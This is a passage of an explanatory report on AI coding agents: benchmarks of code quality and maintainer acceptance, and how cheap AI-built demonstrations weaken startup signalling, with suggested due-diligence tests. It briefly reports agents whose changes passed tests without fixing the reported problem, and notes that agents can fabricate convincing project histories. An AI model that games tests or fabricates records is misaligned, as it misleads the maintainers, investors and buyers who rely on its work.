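GPT 6 Astra has the best strict score, at 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5. Its verbosity is below the human average of 0.19, so the problem of redundant code may be on its way to being solved, but its erosion is still well above the human average. With Opus 5.5, the higher effort setting produced tidier code but slightly fewer correct checkpoints, at four times the cost.

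### Nine apps from one request

The SlopCodeBench problems are command-line tools and servers, which few founders would show to an investor. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) examined the kind of app they might show. In May 2026, da Mota gave three app builders, Lovable, v0 and Replit, the same request three times each, for an app in which visitors to a nature park report animal sightings and safety problems on a map. The program SonarQube then scanned the nine results for known kinds of bad code and estimated how long the repairs would take.

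| Tool | Lines of code per app | Problems per app | Estimated repair time per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 5,600 to 5,800 | 59 to 167 | 4 to 30 hours |
| v0 | 8,800 to 9,500 | 77 to 92 | 5 to 6 hours |
| Replit | 15,700 to 16,800 | 140 to 177 | 9 to 11 hours |

About 60 percent of the lines in Replit's apps were duplicates, while v0's figure never exceeded 7 percent. Each duplicate is another place where somebody may have to repeat an edit. Lovable's most common fault was using functions that the makers of other software had marked for replacement. Such code can run normally until an update removes the old function.

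Lovable's results also varied. It built three apps from the same request, and the estimated repair time was four hours for one and about 30 hours for each of the others. An investor could not infer an app's condition from the tool that built it, or even from another app that the tool had built from the same request.

The comparison included only three apps per tool, too few to establish which builder is best. The repair times are SonarQube's estimates for the problems it flagged, and da Mota did not ask anyone to add a feature to the apps.

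### Whether maintainers would accept the change

Many products are built by changing an existing program. A maintainer, the person responsible for the code, decides whether to accept each change. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether maintainers would accept changes that pass automated tests.

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems that users had reported in open-source projects. An agent writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR had four active maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI because a maintainer would often insist on them.

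Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or with their own projects' past decisions. To measure this, METR included 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

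Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with 35 points without it. With a 24-point gap, a model that passed the tests on 60 percent of the problems would have an adjusted score of about 36 percent. According to METR, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. With newer models, the problems tended to be less serious. Claude 4 Opus passed the full review barely more often than its predecessor, but it failed less often on the tests and more often on code quality. The next model in the series improved mostly on code quality.

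METR stresses that the agents had one attempt. A human developer whose change was rejected would normally read the comments and submit a better version, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. So the study shows that a benchmark score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers on its own, but it does not show the limit of what the agent could do with feedback. The human fixes in the sample were also short, averaging about 17 lines, much less than a new product feature usually takes.

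The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in June that models had already shown they could write correct code, and that the benchmark would test whether a maintainer would accept it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task is a real, difficult problem from an open-source project. The benchmark checks the agent's solution against hidden tests and a list of requirements written by maintainers, which covers regressions, style and the project's conventions. The scoring therefore addresses METR's question, although a fixed list cannot cover everything a maintainer might notice.

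The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, an ordinary test of fixing real software, and 29.3 percent on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent and 13.4 percent, respectively. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the differences in scores do not isolate the effect of maintainers' standards.

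Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the highest in the comparison. This score suggests that the best models now meet a demanding standard on about half of these tasks. The rise from 29.3 to 49.1 percent is not an exact measure of progress, because Cognition changed the benchmark between the two results.

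### Evidence that the predicted trouble has not come

Some recent results on changing existing software are much better than those of SlopCodeBench. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 real tasks in Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and completed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Half of the runs took less than five and a half minutes, and all 63 cost $75 in total. An established framework like Rails prescribes where most code goes, so an agent has fewer chances to make the design mistakes that SlopCodeBench was built to provoke.

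Agents have also made changes across very large programs. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic relayed a report from the payment company Stripe about a migration, which means converting code to a new version or method without changing its behaviour. The model converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, and Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The account comes from a customer through the vendor, and it doesn't include a count of the errors that people had to fix afterwards. Migrations also suit agents unusually well because the old program already defines the correct behaviour, which isn't the case for a change such as a salon's new cancellation policy.

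*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a handover from one developer to another. It was a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and others did so without one. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned this code to extend without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, the people who inherited it should have taken longer.

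Developers who took over AI-assisted code were slightly faster on average than those who took over code written without an assistant, and their code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the first phase, using an assistant had cut the median time for the task by about 31 percent, without noticeably slowing the developers who later took over the code.

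This is better evidence on maintainability than a count of complex functions, because people did the maintenance. But the developers in the first group used an assistant on an application that already had a structure, and they could read its code and fix anything they disliked. The result may not carry over to a founder who accepts 10,000 lines unread. The study also tested only one extension, so it does not show what happens after twenty.

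Some practitioners have also changed their minds. The software executive Pawel Brodzinski had predicted that development with AI would slow down, but admitted in April 2026 that it had not. This is only one person's judgement, but it carries more weight than a vendor's claim because it went against his own prediction. The slowdown could still come later.

The literature as a whole suggests the opposite, though the evidence is thin. Siddeeq and colleagues identified 15 studies that found software harder to maintain over time, two with positive findings, one with mixed findings and one that found no effect. Only 11 of the 39 sources that discussed the subject included any measurements. One of the stronger studies in the review examined code repositories and found that warnings from automated scanners had risen by about 18 percent and code complexity by 39 percent, even as the gains in speed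 faded.

The review also found very little evidence on whether the speed lasts. Only six comparable sources reported a long-term effect on productivity, which was mixed in five and negative in one. Counts of papers do not measure the size of an effect, and many of these papers tested older tools. Siddeeq and colleagues conclude that the findings do not settle whether vibe coding helps or harms on balance.

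### Proofs in place of tests

Agents can also make changes safer by proving properties of the code. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, rather than only the inputs someone tested, and another program checks each step. Such proofs used to be too expensive for nearly all software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of expert work.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For instance, the proofs for a library used with one family of computer chips show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

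Proofs could help catch regressions in particular. When somebody changes the code, the checker can run again and will reject a proof that no longer holds. If an agent can repair the proof as cheaply as it wrote the original, a small company could protect important properties of its product through hundreds of changes.

Somebody still has to choose which properties to prove. That a program never reads memory it should not means the same thing in every library, but the useful property for the booking app might be that no salon can ever see another salon's clients. A founder who does not think of that requirement will not ask for a proof or a test of it. A proof also does not ensure that the next programmer can understand the code.

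### Which parts of the gap are shrinking

Agents have improved most at completing work that someone else has defined. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to a machine-written brief from the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

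That is a remarkable rise in about a year. But the projects come from fields such as architecture, graphic design and animation, and the evaluators judge a delivered result. The index does not measure what happens when the client asks for changes six months later.

Work inside an organisation looks harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and people graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch's work is mostly research, so the test provides little direct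 evidence about software maintenance, but it does suggest that models with equal benchmark scores can differ considerably in how useful their work is.

The evidence of progress is strongest for single changes to well-organised code, migrations with a known right answer, and proofs of narrowly defined properties. Agents are also writing less redundant code. They have improved much less at repeatedly extending a program that an agent designed, which is the task closest to a founder's. Between GPT 5.5 and GPT 6 Astra, the best strict score on SlopCodeBench rose by only three checkpoints out of 196. However, agents in that benchmark cannot see which tests they fail, whereas a company with paying customers would hear about many of its failures quickly.

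None of these benchmarks covers years of upkeep. The longest problems in SlopCodeBench have eight checkpoints, and GPT 5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each, or about 48 minutes in total. In that time, no outside service changes its rules, nobody discovers a security hole in a package the program depends on, and no update has to preserve customers' data. The requirements are also precise and come with examples. A salon owner is more likely to write that the calendar has been "acting weird since Thursday", and somebody has to work out what that means before an agent can fix it.

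The benchmarks also do not test whether a person can take over code that nobody has read. A buyer who will depend on the app for years, or an investor whose money will pay for its next version, may need someone to do this if the founder leaves. *Echoes of AI* comes closest to testing this, but its code came from professional developers who were free to inspect it. In a comparable trial of vibe-coded software, new engineers would make several rounds of changes to an app whose maker had never looked at the code. Researchers would then compare their time and regressions with those of engineers who had inherited a reviewed version.

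## What a demonstration proves once anyone can make one

Investors and buyers rarely get to run a trial like that before they commit money. They have to judge from what a team shows them whether it can turn its prototype into a product and maintain it, and a young team may have little to show except a demonstration. Economists would call the demonstration a signal, something an evaluator can observe and use to infer a hidden quality, in this case the team's ability to do that work.

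The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why signals can work. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. Even if the degree taught nothing useful, it would identify productive people as long as they found it easier to earn than others did. A signal is informative when it is easier to send for people who have the hidden quality, because they will then send it more often than people who lack it.

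Suppose a first meeting with an investor is worth $10,000 to any software team. A capable team can build a demonstration with $6,000 worth of its time, while a weaker team would get stuck and need $15,000 worth. Only capable teams will build one, so an investor who sees a demonstration knows the team is capable without reading any code. Then an AI tool cuts the cost to $200 for everyone. The demonstrations may be better than before, but weak teams now make them too, so a demonstration no longer shows that a team is capable.

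In practice, there were always some weak teams that managed to build a demonstration and some able teams that didn't bother. In a more realistic example, also with invented numbers, 1,000 teams approach the investor and 300 of them are able.

| | Able teams with a working demonstration | Other teams with one | Chance that a team with a demonstration is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 240 ÷ 310 = 77% |
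| With AI tools | 294 of 300 (98%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | 294 ÷ 854 = 34% |

Before seeing a demonstration, the investor should give each team a 30 percent chance of being able. A working demonstration used to raise that to 77 percent and now raises it only to 34 percent. An investor who still gives demonstrations the old weight will overestimate the teams that have one by 43 points on average. There are also more demonstrations to watch, 854 instead of 310. A missing demonstration has become slightly more informative, since only 4 percent of the teams without one are able, compared with 9 percent before.

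The result depends heavily on how much AI helps the weaker teams. If AI enabled only 30 percent of them to build a demonstration, the figure in the last column would be 58 percent.

### Whether AI helps experts or novices more

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, studied this question for written pitches, such as cover letters and business proposals. In their model, the quality of a pitch, s, is the sum of four things:

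s = a + e + G·b + ε

Here a is the sender's effort, e is expertise, b is the boost that AI gives this particular sender, and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator wants to know e but sees only s, and knows whether AI was available. The screening error is the difference between the evaluator's estimate of someone's expertise and the truth. For an evaluator who makes the best possible use of the pitch, the average squared error is:

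loss = (1 − ρ²)σ²

The term σ² measures how widely expertise varies among senders, and ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality. If the best pitches always come from the greatest experts, ρ is 1 and the loss is zero. If pitch quality is unrelated to expertise, ρ is 0 and the evaluator might as well guess the average expertise for every sender.

AI helps some senders more than others, and the evaluator can't see how much it helped each one. If it improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract that amount and lose no information. In one example, Cowgill and colleagues give expertise and luck a variance of 1 each and the AI boost a variance of 2. Effort doesn't affect the comparison between senders because every sender in the model finds the same amount worthwhile.

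| | Covariance of expertise and AI boost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| AI helps novices more | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| The boost is unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.75 |
| AI helps experts much more | 1 | 0.33 |

In the last case, AI makes screening more accurate because it widens the gap between experts and everyone else. Cowgill and colleagues mention an informal example from the video maker Cleo Abram. She and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. The tool improved both people's pictures, but the artist knew which techniques to ask for and benefited much more.

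*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also reports experiments from 2023. The researchers recruited 343 senders, about half of them job candidates and half entrepreneurs. Each had experience in only one of two fields, such as retail but not education, and wrote pitches for both, so the researchers knew which pitches came from experts. The senders first wrote without AI and could then use ChatGPT to improve the text. In 6,440 evaluations, 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated the chance that a sender had worked in the field.

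The evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT and rated them 4 to 6 percent higher, but they didn't think the senders were more likely to be experts. With or without ChatGPT, they put the chance at 45 percent on average, when the true share was about half. ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell which senders were experts. Screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent, and the evaluators offered 6 to 9 percent more for costlier evidence, such as a background check on a candidate or market research on a business idea.

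This effect is modest and does not appear in every measure. The average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance, but the increase is clearer in proportional terms and in the evaluators' own uncertainty. The evaluators were also poor judges to begin with. Answering "50 percent" every time would have produced a squared error of only 0.25. Of the 734 pitches that evaluators thought were more than 80 percent likely to come from an expert, 394 did. ChatGPT could not remove much information because the evaluators were already getting so little from the pitches.

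ChatGPT reduced screening errors on one of two accuracy measures when senders came from countries where English is not a main language. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts among these senders knew the English vocabulary of their field and could steer ChatGPT better than novices. Among senders from English-speaking countries, novices gained more than experts, and errors rose.

The senders wrote short texts with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and no evaluator saw any software, so applying the results to software demonstrations is an inference. Demonstrations might lose more of their value as evidence than pitches did, because a working demonstration already shows the audience what it came to see, while a pitch can nearly always be improved. Even if AI helps able and weak teams equally, it may enable both to produce a working demonstration.

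The direct evidence on programming is mixed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises earlier trials of coding assistants, in which novices tended to gain more. In a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies, output rose by 26 percent on average, but mostly among junior developers. In another, experienced maintainers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they used AI. These trials used older tools than the agents of 2026.

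Data on newer agents suggest that expertise helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how much the user knew about the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without being a programmer. Novices achieved success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Novices succeeded at least partly in 77 percent of sessions, and the others in 91 to 92 percent. If partial success is enough for a demonstration, the two groups' success rates are about as close as the 80 and 98 percent in the invented example.

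Experts and novices differed more when a session ran into trouble, with experts recovering to a verified success in 15 percent of these sessions and novices in 4 percent. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. These figures come from one vendor, and the same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

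Some differences between makers may appear only when someone else reads their code. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) examines the review work this creates for maintainers of open-source projects. An investor who watches the software run doesn't see that work.

### How employers reacted to cheap cover letters

A hiring website provides evidence of how evaluators adapt when a signal becomes easy to produce. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs, gave workers on its higher membership plans a tool that could write a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Clients could not see who had used it.

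Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the site, using a language model to score how closely each letter addressed the job. Before such models became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took time, and workers who spent more time on it were more likely to complete the job successfully. The letters therefore worked much as Spence's theory predicts.

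In data from after March 2024, the same difference in tailoring was worth about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job, and among letters written with the site's tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time to write.

Those results come from real applications, but Galdin and Silbert's figures on who gets hired come from a simulation. They fitted a model of the market to data from before language models, then removed all of the letters' value as a signal. Simulated clients hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19 percent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a measurement, because real letters kept some of their value.

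In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied more than five million letters from the same site, written for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter was tailored to the job and whether the client contacted the worker fell by 52 percent. It fell by 51 percent among experienced clients and 29 percent among inexperienced ones. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved most, so letters from strong and weak writers became more alike.

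Clients also gave less credit to tailored letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 percent for these letters, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the tool. Some of the people who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but the rest wrote their own letters and got less credit because clients could not tell which letters were generated. A founder who has built a demonstration carefully may have the same problem with investors.

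As letters became less useful, clients relied more on workers' records on the site, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22 percent. A record of past jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but an able newcomer doesn't have one. Records may also be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything clients could see about a worker besides the letter, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

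Even so, Cui and colleagues detected no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. They consider this preliminary because their data end five months after the tool's launch. For now, the finding counts against the more alarming predictions, because clients lost about half of a useful signal without measurable harm to the wider market.

### Evidence that is harder to imitate

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models an evaluator who can ask for two kinds of evidence. One is an artifact, such as a written application, which AI can help produce. The other is hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI does little to help a weak candidate imitate a strong one. By analogy, a software demonstration is an artifact, and a supervised change to the code is hard evidence.

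In the model, AI saves weak senders more effort than strong ones, so weak senders can easily match any small improvement in a strong sender's artifact. To stand out, a strong sender may have to produce something far more elaborate. If the effort outweighs the value of being recognized, strong senders produce the same artifact as weak ones, and the evaluator can't distinguish them. Strong senders can stand out with less effort by providing hard evidence. They work on a better artifact only after supplying as much evidence as the evaluator can examine.

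Vaccari constructs a case in which an evaluator who can examine more hard evidence learns less, because the company that sells the AI assistance changes its product and prices in response. In this case, 95 percent of senders are strong, and a weak sender gains 1 if the evaluator is certain that the sender is strong. The evaluator's capacity is the largest loss the hard test can impose on a weak sender.

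When the capacity is zero, strong senders can stand out only with a costly artifact, so they buy a lot of AI assistance to make one. The AI company earns most by serving them, and the evaluator can identify them from their artifacts. When the capacity is 0.9, the hard test already deters most imitation, so strong senders need only a small artifact and buy little assistance. The company now earns more by helping weak senders match everyone else. A weak sender who blends in is judged 95 percent likely to be strong, which is worth the 0.9 cost of the hard test. All senders submit the same evidence, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. If the capacity reaches 1, weak senders no longer gain from imitating strong ones, and the hard test separates the two groups without the artifact.

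The case proves that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. It requires an AI company with enough market power to choose whom to serve. When several companies offer the same technology in Vaccari's model, competition drives their prices down to cost and the signals reveal ability. Coding tools have several competing sellers. And if only 30 percent of teams were able, as in the earlier example, hardly any weak team would pay 0.9 to pass as able. In practice, a test should be hard enough that a weak team would not find passing it worth the effort.

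### Six tests for an investor or a buyer

The theory suggests that investors and buyers look for tasks that remain much easier for a capable team than for a weak one, even when both have the same coding agent. Such tasks are more informative if the team cannot prepare for them, or if the evidence takes months to accumulate.

Some evaluators already use lists of such tasks for due diligence, the checks investors and buyers make before committing money. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, published at the University of Tennessee in July 2026, is for investors in AI companies and starts with three questions for a 15-minute call. One is whether the team can give a live, unscripted demonstration using inputs the evaluator supplies on the spot. Another is what the company's three biggest customers use the product for every day. One of the main things the framework checks for is people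 secretly doing the work attributed to the AI. It offers no evidence that companies with good answers do better later.

The tests below apply to any small web product, and their costs are rough estimates.

An unscripted run on the evaluator's own data is the easiest test to arrange. For the salon booking app, the evaluator could bring a week of bookings from a real salon with the names changed, including a mother who books for two daughters at once and an appointment that someone moved three times. The run tests whether the app can handle inputs the presenter did not choose, and it may expose placeholders like the stock sentence in DAPLab's journal app. It takes an hour or two, mostly to prepare the data. As agents get better at anticipating odd inputs, evaluators will learn less about the team from a successful run, though they will still learn something about the app.

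An unannounced change request tests maintainability. The evaluator lists about 20 things the app can already do and confirms that they work, asks for a new feature such as a waiting list, and then checks that all 20 still work. The team can use its normal tools. The test takes a day or two, and for a larger change the evaluator should probably pay for the team's time. Agents are good at single changes to well-organised code, so one request may be too easy. Three or four requests that build on each other would be more informative, since agents still struggle with sequences like those in SlopCodeBench.

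An evaluator can use two customer accounts to check whether the app keeps customers' data apart. On a test copy of the app, and with the owner's permission, the evaluator enters a client under one salon and tries to reach the record from another salon's account. The test should include requests sent directly to the server, as in the tests by Shuvo and colleagues. Someone with basic security knowledge needs an hour or two. Once teams expect the test, passing it will show little about their ability, because a weak team can ask its agent to add the missing check. The check will still make the salon's clients safer, which is what a buyer wanted, but an investor will need another way to judge the founders.

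A forced failure shows how the product and its team cope when something goes wrong. On the same test copy, the evaluator cuts the connection to the payment company in the middle of a booking, then deletes the database and asks the team to restore it. The evaluator records how long the team takes to notice, how long the recovery takes and how many bookings are lost. UT Ventures asks similar questions, including how quickly the company detects and responds to failures, but a team could answer with an untested plan written by an AI. A drill takes about half a day, plus the cost of the copy. Anthropic's figures give some reason to expect that it would distinguish expert teams from novice ones, since experts had nearly four times the novices' success rate after trouble and only about twice their rate overall. Better agents may narrow that difference by diagnosing failures themselves. That might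 satisfy a buyer, provided the agent also works when the founders are unavailable.

Operating records are logs, error reports, support messages and hosting bills from months of use. They show whether customers rely on the app and what the team did when it broke. An evaluator can read a sample in a few hours. But new teams have no such records, so requiring them puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as work histories do on Freelancer.com. Agents can also fabricate records. Willison produced a project with a long and convincing history in half an hour. Evidence from outside the team is safer, such as a statement from the payment company or a conversation with a customer the evaluator picks from the full customer list.

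Finally, an engineer on the team can explain the code to the evaluator's engineer, who picks something important, such as the check for double bookings, and asks what happens if two requests arrive at the same moment. They can then change the code together and see whether the answer was right. This takes an hour or two of an experienced engineer's time and shows whether anyone on the team understands the software. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends a similar approach to hiring, in which candidates may use AI if the job involves it, and the employer assesses how they check its output and whether they can explain and modify the result. It also warns that in a remote interview, an AI system can supply answers fast enough to hide who did the reasoning, so it is better to meet in person.

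### What a test adds, and how long it lasts

In the invented example, 854 teams have a demonstration and 294 of them are able. Suppose 70 percent of able teams and 10 percent of the others would pass one of these tests. About 206 able teams and 56 others would then pass, so passing raises the chance that a team is able from 34 to 79 percent. That is slightly higher than a demonstration alone used to indicate. About 88 able teams would fail, making up about 15 percent of all the teams that fail.

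The calculation assumes that among equally able teams, those with a demonstration are no more likely than the rest to pass the test. This assumption could fail, since an unusually good agent might help a weak team both make a demonstration and pass the test. That would change the result little here because most teams have a demonstration. Even if every team that could pass the test also had one, the result would be 75 percent.

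The assumption matters more when an evaluator combines tests. If a second test had the same pass rates and were independent of the first, passing both would raise the chance to 96 percent, but if the same teams pass both, the chance stays at 79 percent. A forced failure and a conversation about the code are therefore likely to be more informative together than two unscripted runs.

Pass rates will also change as agents improve. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how this happened to a hiring test at Anthropic. Starting in early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates took the test, in which they had four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip and could use AI. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's coding agent. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them.

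Hume made the test harder and cut the time to two hours. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within that limit. Hume then replaced the test with puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language, which he chose because models' training data contained little like it. Early scores corresponded to the quality of candidates' past work, but he regretted that the test no longer resembled the job. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then.

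An evaluator can check whether a test still distinguishes able teams from others by first giving it to a current agent working without a team. If the agent passes, a team's pass is almost no evidence of the team's ability. In the example, if better agents raised the pass rates to 90 percent for able teams and 50 percent for the others, the chance that a passing team is able would be only 49 percent.

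Some evaluators may prefer to ban AI during the test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that such bans may restore a signal's value. It cites the programming site Stack Overflow, where answers became longer and showed more expertise after the site banned AI-generated content, although fewer people took part. Hume rejected a ban, partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Software teams do too, so a ban would show how well their members program unaided, which they may rarely do again.

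### If agents can also maintain the software

All of this assumes that the team's ability matters. Cowgill and colleagues make the same assumption about employers, but acknowledge that AI might replace some of the expertise employers now look for. If an agent can fix the booking app, extend it and restore it after a failure, a salon may have no reason to care whether the founder can.

Suppose, in the example, that 60 percent of able teams but only 10 percent of the others eventually deliver a reliable product. An investor who picks a team with a demonstration then has a 27 percent chance of getting a reliable product, or 49 percent if the investor also requires the team to pass the original test. If agents raised the other teams' delivery rate to 50 percent, those chances would be 53 and 58 percent. The test would then improve the odds by about 4 points instead of 22, and might not be worth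 spending a day on.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) point out in *AI and the Market for Signals* that AI-generated work has a market value even when it signals nothing about its maker. A salon that needs a booking page for one month, for example, can use the demonstration prototype itself. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also consider a longer-term drawback. Doing work normally builds skill as well as signalling it, so people who buy the output from an AI may never acquire the skill.

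The strength of the objection today depends on which ability the evaluator means. Anthropic's figures suggest that a coding background already matters much less than it did. But in the same data, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Users who understood the problem also got better results. The founder of a salon-booking app may therefore need to know more about salons than about databases, and some of the tests should cover that knowledge.

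The evidence that agents can maintain software alone is weaker, and *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that few studies have looked at one person directing a team of agents. Until there is better evidence, an evaluator can let the team use agents in the change-request and forced-failure tests, and judge the team and its tools together. If they pass repeatedly, it matters less whether the people or the agents did the work.

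For investors, though, agents that can maintain anything create another problem. If any team could use agents to build and maintain a booking app, a rival could do the same, and a large salon chain could make its own instead of paying for one. UT Ventures asks founders what would remain defensible if OpenAI or Google released the main function of their product tomorrow.

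## How demonstrations enter funding decisions

A start-up often first raises money from professional investors in a seed round, when it may have few customers or none. If it then gains customers, it may raise a larger round, called Series A. Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies and expect many of those companies to fail. Suppose the founder of the salon booking app asks one of these firms for $500,000. The firm may see the demonstration several times before it invests, and may take it as evidence of something different each time.

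*Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024) describes the usual steps in a venture capital deal. The founder pitches informally and then formally. The investors meet the team again, call references and customers, consult experts and build financial models. If they are satisfied, they offer a term sheet, a mostly non-binding document that proposes an amount and the rights they would get in return. After more checks, both sides sign the final contract. Survey figures cited in the paper suggest that about 100 start-ups begin this process for each one that gets funded, and that investors spend an average of 118 hours on due diligence per deal.

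At the pitch, a demonstration mainly shows that the idea is feasible. *The Fundraising of AI Startups* (Zhu and Motohashi, 2024) quotes an earlier interview study of software founders: "Without a prototype, most professional investors will not take you seriously." But a prototype adds little when the idea is clearly feasible, as with software that books haircuts. It is more informative when the idea might not work at all, as with software that detects a disease from photographs of skin, though even then the presenter may have chosen the photographs.

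When investors check a company, they use the demonstration to judge its team. They concentrate on the people when a company is very young, because there is often little else to analyse. Demonstrations are now easy to make, which has weakened this inference about the team more than any other.

Investors can also look at how fast the app changes between meetings. An investor may mention on Monday that salons need a waiting list, and the founder may show one on Thursday. That speed used to suggest a quick engineer. Now it may mostly reflect the speed of the coding agent, though it still shows that the founder listened.

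The price depends largely on demand, and a demonstration contains no evidence of demand unless salon owners have used the app. By Series A, new investors will want to see customers and revenue.

### Prototypes and checks before coding agents

Zhu and Motohashi studied how prototypes affected fundraising before generated demonstrations were common. They took 396 American AI start-ups founded between 2010 and 2017 and searched old copies of their websites for words such as "platform", "software", "API" and "demo". If any appeared before a company's Series A round, the company counted as having a prototype. By this measure, 48 percent had one.

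The average company took 50 months to reach Series A. After adjusting for differences such as the company's age and the founders' experience, Zhu and Motohashi estimate that companies with a prototype got there about four and a half months sooner. In a second statistical model, the reduction was only 3.5 percent, or less than two months. Having a prototype made no detectable difference to the amount raised.

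Zhu and Motohashi conclude that prototypes worked mainly by attracting potential customers, because the effect nearly disappeared once they accounted for growth in visits to each website. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their published formula for growth divides a score by the time from founding to Series A, which is also what they are trying to explain. Faster funding therefore automatically raises the growth figure. If two companies both have a score of 70, but one reaches Series A after 35 months and the other after 70, their growth figures are 2 and 1.

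Every company in the sample raised a Series A round, so the study cannot show whether a prototype improved the chance of getting funded. The study also infers that a company had a prototype from a word on its website, a crude measure that would count a consultancy advertising "software".

Fu and Taylor used anonymous location data from mobile phones to measure how much due diligence investors did. If a phone was regularly near an investor's or start-up's office during working days, they treated it as an employee's. They counted visits between the two offices as meetings, and measured due diligence as the total length of these meetings in the 18 months before an investment. The measure covers about 22,000 American deals from January 2018 to January 2023.

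The phone location data contain no meetings for 95 percent of the deals. The investors may still have met the founders, because the data miss video calls, meetings in restaurants and meetings where phones were not sharing their location. Deals with at least one recorded meeting averaged 32 hours of meeting time.

In those deals, investors checked less when they had more competition. When twice as many rival firms per month were meeting the start-up, the eventual investor spent 13 percent less time with it. Investors also spent less time when they were busy with other deals or far away. Diligence was especially low in 2021 and early 2022, when venture firms were making deals unusually quickly. The hedge fund Tiger Global closed 354 deals in 2021 and sometimes offered a term sheet within 48 hours, according to an account that Fu and Taylor quote.

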